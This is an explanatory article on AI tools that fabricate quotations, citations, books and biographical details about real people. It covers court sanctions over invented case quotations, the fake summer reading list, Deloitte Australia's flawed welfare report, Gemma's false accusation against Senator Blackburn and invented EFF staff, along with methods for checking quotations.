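*AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (2025), a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, comes closest to measuring how often AI tools attribute real words to the wrong source. The researchers gave eight AI search tools word-for-word extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and never declined to answer.

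These three tests date from 2025, and companies have since replaced the models. They also concern news articles, which a search tool can usually find. A sentence from a printed book or a broadcast may not be on any web page, and the assistant then depends on what the model has stored.

### Invented sentences from real court opinions

Court filings provide unusually well-documented examples because lawyers quote judges constantly and their opponents check the quotations. The first to attract wide attention was in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), where a brief written with ChatGPT cited seven nonexistent court cases. One of the invented opinions listed a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, as a panel member.

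Three years later, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Higginbotham's own court, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, dealt with false quotations from real cases. Elrod (2026), writing for the court, observes that the problem now often takes this form, which is harder to recognise than fake cases. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a lawyer's reply brief, filed in a dispute over penalties for a badly researched lawsuit.

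Six of the 16 quotations supposedly came from two Supreme Court rulings, nine from seven federal appeals court rulings, and one from the opposing side's brief. For example, the lawyer quoted the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* as stating, "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices." Judges have written many sentences like this, so a model can easily compose another.

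The lawyer first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges could not find the quotations in the summaries on the websites she named. She later said that she had used AI only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her and concluded that AI had drafted much or all of the brief. They ordered her to pay $2,500 and added that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

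At least one of the 16 closely resembles a real sentence. The brief's version differs by three words from FindLaw's text of the Supreme Court's *Fox v. Vice*. The table also shows an altered quotation from *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal*, which appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

| Case | Real text | Text in the lawyer's brief |
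|---|---|---|
| *Fox v. Vice* | "only the portion of his fees that he would not have paid" | "only the portion of their fees that they would not have incurred" |
| *Ohio Valley* | "typically limited to the administrative record that was available to the agency" | "limited to the administrative record that was before the agency" |

The change to the *Fox* quotation does not alter the rule. In *Ohio Valley*, the missing "typically" turns a usual practice into a fixed rule. The real passage goes on to explain why courts in certain environmental cases are willing to look beyond the record, so the lawyer cited it for nearly the opposite of its point.

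That lawyer was a federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience. He testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. His brief also attributed the phrases "mere allegations" and "must have considered" to *Ohio Valley*, where neither appears, and cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. The court publicly reprimanded him.

The court also noted that the legal arguments in his filings were valid. McIntyre similarly told the Times that a disputed phrase would have been an acceptable description of his work without the quotation marks. Deleting the marks can therefore fix an invented quotation, but only if the remaining sentence is an accurate paraphrase.

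In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, one side's lawyers filed a brief containing false quotations. The day after their opponents pointed these out, the lawyers admitted that they had used AI to revise the brief and filed a corrected version. According to Will (2026), they removed quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. The corrected brief still cited one case for the idea that company managers nearly always have a personal financial stake in the business, but that case is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain the idea. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI and had left the checking of citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

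By 18 February 2026, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 239 cases of AI hallucinations by lawyers in the United States. Court records do not show how often models invent quotations, because they include only the filings that somebody challenged, and nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers wrote with the same tools.

### Telling the kinds apart

The best way to start checking a quotation is to search the full text of the named source for the exact sentence, then for a short, distinctive fragment, because an exact search misses altered quotations. Searching *Fox* for the brief's whole sentence would find nothing, but searching for "but for the frivolous claim" would lead to the real one. A working link does not prove that a quotation is accurate, and Harbinger's page advises readers to confirm that the exact words appear on the linked page.

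If a quoted sentence is missing from the source it is credited to, the next step is to look for it in other sources. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) did this with the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery", which a filing had credited to a real Delaware case. The judge found that the case concerned a request for an arrest warrant and did not contain the sentence. She could not find it in any other case, in Delaware or elsewhere.

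For quotations outside the law, the dates of the search results matter most. Text from before late 2022, when chatbots became widely available, almost certainly came from a person. If books or newspapers from before then credit the quotation to the same famous person, any error is probably inherited, and the earliest appearance may show who really said it. If the words appear in another work by the same speaker, as with Broussard's radio interview, only the source is wrong. Finding nothing suggests that the quotation is invented, although old broadcasts and letters are often not online.

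When the searches are inconclusive, it can help to open several new chats with web search turned off and ask in each what the person said on the topic, without supplying the words. A quotation the model invents will usually change from chat to chat, while one it has stored should come back almost word for word. Chats can easily agree on a single fact, such as a city, by coincidence, but agreement on a passage as long as the one credited to Swisher would be strong evidence that the model had stored it. The test doesn't work if the software always picks the most likely word, because the reply will then be the same every time.

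| Kind | Named source | Search of text from before late 2022 | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sentence | Does not contain it | Finds nothing | Wording changes |
| Altered quotation | Contains a near match | Finds the near match | Wording changes slightly |
| Inherited misattribution | Missing, or does not contain it | Finds the same words with the same false credit | Same words and same person |
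| Real sentence, wrong source | Does not contain it | Finds the words in another work by the same person | Same words, but the source may change |

If a model gives a quotation in the same words each time, it has stored the text, but the text may still be false. Repeated sampling alone would therefore pass the line attributed to Voltaire as genuine.

Asking the person quoted also helps, if they are alive. Swisher and Barrett could reject their quotations outright, and Barrett could explain why the ideas were not hers. McIntyre was less certain, because the thoughts were close to his own and few people remember every phrase they have used.

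An invented quotation can also become an inherited one. The sentences that Rosenbaum credited to Swisher and Barrett now appear in the first edition and in news reports about it. If other writers copy them without the correction, later models could learn them as real quotations and repeat them word for word. A search by date would still find no copies from before May 2026.

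## Case reports: invented books, biographies and staff

Invented quotations and false references in academic papers have reached the public. Chatbots, and people who relied on them, have also attributed nonexistent novels, scandals and employees to real people and organizations.

The table lists eight incidents from 2023 to 2026 involving false details about real subjects. Three involve the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that has published its own accounts of what happened.

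| Incident | Invented detail | Who exposed it | Tool | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on the radio host Mark Walters, 2023 | An embezzlement claim | The journalist who had asked | ChatGPT | A court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 |
| Summer reading list in two US newspapers, May 2025 | Novels by living authors | Readers | ChatGPT or Claude | The distributor dropped the writer |
| US "Make America Healthy Again" report, May 2025 | Studies by real researchers | NOTUS, a news site | Not confirmed | The White House posted a corrected version |
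| Arabian Post article, June 2025 | An EFF expert | EFF | Not confirmed | The site removed the article |
| WinBuzzer articles, June to August 2025 | Writings by real EFF staff | EFF | AI tools, not named | The editor apologised |
| Deloitte Australia's welfare report, July 2025 | Books and articles by real academics | A legal academic | Generative AI, product unclear | Deloitte agreed to repay its final instalment |
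| Gemma on Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025 | A sexual misconduct accusation | Blackburn | Google's Gemma | Google removed Gemma from one website |
| News-USA Today articles, 2026 | Five EFF experts and an executive director | EFF | Not confirmed | EFF got no answer |

### Novels that do not exist

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed "Heat Index", a summer guide of more than 50 pages. Ten of the 15 books it recommended did not exist. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, which broke the story, describes two of the invented plots. One is a family saga about rising sea levels, with touches of magical realism, attributed to Isabel Allende. The other is a thriller about a programmer who discovers that an AI system has become conscious, attributed to Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*.

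The list also credited Min Jin Lee with "Nightshade Market", a novel set in Seoul's underground economy. Lee replied on X that she had not written such a novel and would not write one, according to *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025).

These errors are consistent with each writer's profile. Allende is known for magical realism, Weir for science-heavy thrillers and Lee for *Pachinko*, a novel about a Korean family, so someone who knew their work would probably find the plots plausible.

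IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, reports that the list's real books included Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse* (1954) and André Aciman's *Call Me by Your Name* (2007). People have been mentioning those titles for years, but a list for summer 2025 would normally include new novels, and a model without web access cannot have learned titles published after its training ended. That could explain why the list mixed invented books with much older real ones, though the writer's exact request is not public.

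Beres and Warzel (2025) report in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* that the writer, a freelancer named Marco Buscaglia, admitted using ChatGPT. The same day, he told The Washington Post that he wasn't sure whether he had used ChatGPT or Claude. He had thought of looking at Goodreads or calling local bookshops before he asked a chatbot.

Nobody caught the errors before publication. Buscaglia said he sent his first draft to King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made material to newspapers, which apparently accepted it without substantive changes. King Features banned AI-written content, but he had not disclosed that he had used AI. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for the Sun-Times' owner explains that the company did not review such inserts because it assumed the supplier had. Searching for each title on a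 bookseller's website would have exposed the invented ones in minutes.

King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia. The Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition, did not charge subscribers for the issue, and began requiring material it buys from outside suppliers to meet its newsroom's standards, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*.

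### Studies credited to real academics

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalises some welfare recipients. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes how Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found nonexistent works in the footnotes of Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025. The report also attributed an invented passage from a court ruling to "Justice Davis", a misspelling of Justice Jennifer Davies's name.

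Staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations then checked the references one by one. Their findings appear in the department's *Documents Released Under FOI*, a set of files it disclosed under freedom-of-information law. The entries for famous books, such as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* and Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law*, were accurate. But for ten works by named scholars, staff found either no match or only a different title. An article may exist even if staff could not find it, but Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, confirmed that two books credited to her were not real.

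Four of the false entries show how close they came to real publications:

| Author | What Deloitte cited | Nearest real work in the department's files |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa Burton Crawford | *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (Federation Press, 2021) | A chapter she co-wrote in *The Automated State* (Federation Press, 2021) |
| Lisa Burton Crawford | *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (Federation Press, 2021) | *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* (Federation Press, 2017) |
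| Terry Carney | "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" (2024) | "Automation and conditionality: towards 'virtual' social security?" (2024), in the same issue of the same journal |
| Carolyn Adams | An article on choice and responsibility in social security (2012) | An article on Australia's information commissioner (2014) |

The false Carney entry has the correct author, journal, year and issue, but only the title and possibly the page numbers are wrong. As with the invented paper attributed to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, the parts that recur across many references were correct.

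A real title could also mislead the department's checkers. Deloitte's final report placed another Carney article in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*, while a companion document placed an article with the same title in the *Monash University Law Review*. The checkers marked both entries accurate, although one is presumably wrong. Before publication, the department had sent Deloitte a list of 12 footnote faults, but these were broken links and missing page numbers, and checking links cannot detect an invented book cited without one.

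Many accounts of the case name GPT-4o as the tool because the revised report disclosed it. *Documents released under FOI*, a second set of files from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, includes an official's account of what Deloitte had told Australia's finance department. Deloitte said it had used generative AI to analyse computer code, with permission, and also to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. It confirmed that the tools used for the last two tasks had probably contributed to the errors. The GPT-4o disclosure covers only the technical work, so the tool that completed the citations remains unnamed.

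The web addresses in two footnotes run into stray text such as "dewr.gov.au+2", which looks like the source labels in ChatGPT's search replies. If somebody copied those footnotes from a chatbot, the chatbot was probably searching the web at the time. The entries for the false books contain no such text, so this doesn't establish how those books arose.

Asking a model to complete a citation also makes it less likely to decline. If a user supplies "Crawford, rule of law, Centrelink" (Australia's welfare agency) and asks for a full reference, the expected reply is a title, a publisher and a year. The model could still leave the title blank, but the user has not suggested that option.

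Deloitte at first planned to tell the press that a few titles did not fully match their sources. In September the department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the A$440,000 that Tadros and Karp give as the report's price. Deloitte agreed. The department kept the recommendations, but Rudge argued that nobody could trust them.

In May 2025, two months before Deloitte's report, a commission led by U.S. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that it also cited several studies that did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written a paper on adolescents' mental health that the report credited to her. The White House blamed formatting and posted a corrected version. The Washington Post found that some of the report's web addresses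 contained a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to sources. This suggests that the commission used ChatGPT or a related tool, but the government did not confirm which one.

In May 2026, Techdirt's *Hallucinations* reported that South Africa had withdrawn its national AI policy, which was written with the help of AI and contained fake citations.

### False accusations and a false job

In 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about how Gemma, Google's family of open models, had replied to the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" According to the letter, which her office published, Gemma described an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate and linked to news stories. Blackburn wrote that the accusation, the trooper and the stories did not exist, and that her campaign was in 1998.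 The links led to error pages and unrelated articles.

Gemma's reply was correct about the state and the office she had run for, but little else. The crime was already in the question, so the model only had to add an accuser and a setting.

Questions like this also differ from a request for a missing date, because there was no accusation to report. The right reply was "I don't know of any." People seldom write that a politician has never faced a particular accusation, so a model has little text from which to learn that answer. It would have to infer from the absence of any such story that the event probably never happened.

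Retellings introduced a further error. Outlook Business dates the invented accusation to 1998, apparently mixing up Gemma's false year with Blackburn's correction.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try its models, saying that people who were not developers had been asking the model factual questions, a use it had not intended. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone can download the model's weights, so the change reduced casual use but did not correct the model's answers. In November 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn rejected Google's reply (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025).

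Blackburn had earlier raised similar fabrications about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who was suing Google for defamation, at a Senate hearing. According to The Dallas Express, she alleged that Gemma had invented child-rape accusations against him.

Such suits can be hard to win. In 2023 a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled against him. The journalist had not believed or published the claim, and OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong.

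Walters's fame also hurt his case in court. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A software company seldom knows what a particular reply contains before a user reads it. The people models most readily generate text about may therefore find it hardest to win damages.

Most false biographical details are far milder. "Heat Index" quoted Mark Ellison on hammocks and described him as a manager at Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison told Beres and Warzel that he had never worked for the park service. He does live and work in the region, where he founded a forest-therapy company, and he once wrote about hammocks for North Carolina's tourism board. The false job fits the region and the subject. Ellison is not famous, but a little published text was evidently enough to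 make the error plausible.

### Staff who never worked there

The same supplement quoted "Dr. Catherine Furst", described as a food anthropologist at Cornell University. Beres and Warzel could find no sign that she existed, and Cornell told them that she did not work there.

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) named five supposed EFF staff members whom News-USA Today had quoted over the previous two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. None of them exists. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published an article quoting "Executive Director Jared Cohen", who does not hold that job.

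Some of the names resemble those of real people. EFF's executive director from 2015 was Cindy Cohn, whose surname differs from Cohen by one letter. A real Jared Cohen founded a technology unit at Google, and Mikko Hyppönen is a well-known Finnish security expert. This could be coincidence, but a language model would also tend to produce names that appear near the subject in text.

Judging by the web addresses Techdirt links to, EFF seems to have had little to do with several of the stories. One is about a man missing in Japan, and another is about a 3D model of a video-game character. Only one of the five, about police use of licence-plate cameras, is clearly on a subject EFF campaigns about.

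Journalists quote EFF often, so a model's training data will contain many sentences in which a named EFF expert comments on the news. The model can learn the form of these sentences without learning many of the names. In Li and Shi's test, models had likewise learned much more about Perplexity than about one of its founders.

False quotations can also involve real staff. In September 2025 EFF described articles in WinBuzzer, a technology site, that cited nonexistent writings by Corynne McSherry and Eva Galperin. Both invented quotations contained the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card", which suggests that the software was imitating how a campaign group talks more than either woman's own style.

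WinBuzzer's editor, Markus Kasanmascheff, admitted that he used AI tools for research and citations, and said they invented quotations for EFF in particular but usually not for others. Of these incidents, this one comes closest to a comparison between subjects, and it fits the idea that models invent more about familiar organizations. But he was recalling his own experience after a complaint, and he did not count errors for other organizations. He would also have been less likely to hear about errors from groups that do not look for them.

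The Arabian Post, another news site, quoted "Linh Nguyen" of EFF, whom nobody at the organization could recall. The site's editors removed the article after EFF complained.

Other invented people in the news are evidence of deception, not of gaps in a model's knowledge. Tobitt's list for Press Gazette includes articles submitted under false identities. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of one writer only when the name on an invoice did not match. Someone who invents a byline may use a chatbot to write the article, but the false name need not come from the model.

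### Why these incidents became public

Errors about famous subjects are more likely to be noticed. Min Jin Lee could tell a large audience that she had not written a novel attributed to her, and Blackburn could question Google at a Senate hearing. Few journalists would report a private person's correction.

The earlier made-up test on famous and obscure people shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose that one in 50 errors about famous people reaches the news, compared with one in 2,000 about obscure people:

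| | Famous people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 70 | 240 |
| Chance that an error is reported | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected news reports | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| Share of all wrong answers | 23% | 77% |
| Share of all news reports | 92% | 8% |

Three-quarters of the model's errors concern obscure people, but someone who knew only the news reports would conclude that most concern famous ones. The reported incidents therefore cannot show whether fame makes fabrication more common. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted reading lists contained only real books, either.

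Detection also depends on who happens to read the text. Rudge, who flagged two of Crawford's supposed books, works at the same university as Crawford. The false EFF quotations were discovered because EFF looked into them, and WinBuzzer had reused one in two later stories before its editor acknowledged it. News stories may also cite invented staff at organizations that don't follow their press coverage closely.

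The evidence needed to identify the cause is also usually private. Blackburn published the question that Gemma answered, which is rare. Buscaglia described only the kind of help he asked for, and Deloitte described only the tasks. Even a published question doesn't show any hidden instructions, earlier messages or settings, or how many times somebody asked before getting the false reply.

Web search makes it harder to tell where a chatbot's error came from. Ellison suggested that his article about hammocks might explain why his name came up. If the chatbot found that article and misread it, his false job is more like the Google summary that confused Ashley MacIsaac with another man than an answer from stored facts. The invented novels could also have come from a web page, though nobody has reported finding an earlier page that listed them.

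### Which cases fit a misfire

Public incidents can be evidence that a model recognised a name but lacked the requested fact. To show that recognising the name caused the model to fabricate an answer, researchers would have to compare its responses to familiar and unfamiliar names.

Blackburn's case fits best because the question is public, the model is known, and its reply correctly placed her in Tennessee politics. The broken links also suggest that the model wrote them itself, since a search tool would normally return pages that exist.

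Even this case lacks a comparison with unknown or fictional people. In Jung and Gonen's tests, Gemma 3 12B seldom declined to answer open questions about invented things. If the Gemma model that Blackburn complained about behaved the same way, it might also have invented an accusation against an unknown state senator, and then recognising her name would not explain the failure. Anyone with the same version of Gemma could test this by asking many times about Blackburn and about fictional senators, then comparing how often it declined to answer.

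The reading list is the next best fit, because the authors are famous and the invented titles match their work, but it remains uncertain because neither the chatbot nor the prompt is known. The false works in the Deloitte report also fit their authors, but a tool asked to complete a citation may fill in the gaps whether or not the name is familiar. WinBuzzer's false quotations resemble a misfire triggered by an organization's name, and the editor's remark supports this, but the site did not identify its tools.

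The remaining incidents cannot be classified. ChatGPT made the error about Walters when summarising a linked document, so the information it lacked was the document's contents. Nobody has confirmed which tool, if any, produced the false studies in the American health report or the invented staff in the Arabian Post and News-USA Today.
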